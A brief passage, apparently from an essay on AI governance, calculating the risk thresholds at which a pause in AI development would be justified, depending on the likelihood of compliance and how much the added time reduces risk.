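If compliance is 50% likely (*c*) and the extra time reduces the risk by one-fifth (*s*), this threshold is about 2.4%, so the low risk estimate doesn't justify a halt but the high one easily does. If compliance is only 10% likely, the threshold rises to about 12%. If compliance is 50% likely but the time reduces the risk by only one-fiftieth, the threshold is about 24%, and even someone who puts the risk at 25% has little reason to support the halt. Economic losses or a greater chance of dictatorship would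 raise all of these thresholds, while better verification would lower them by making compliance more likely.
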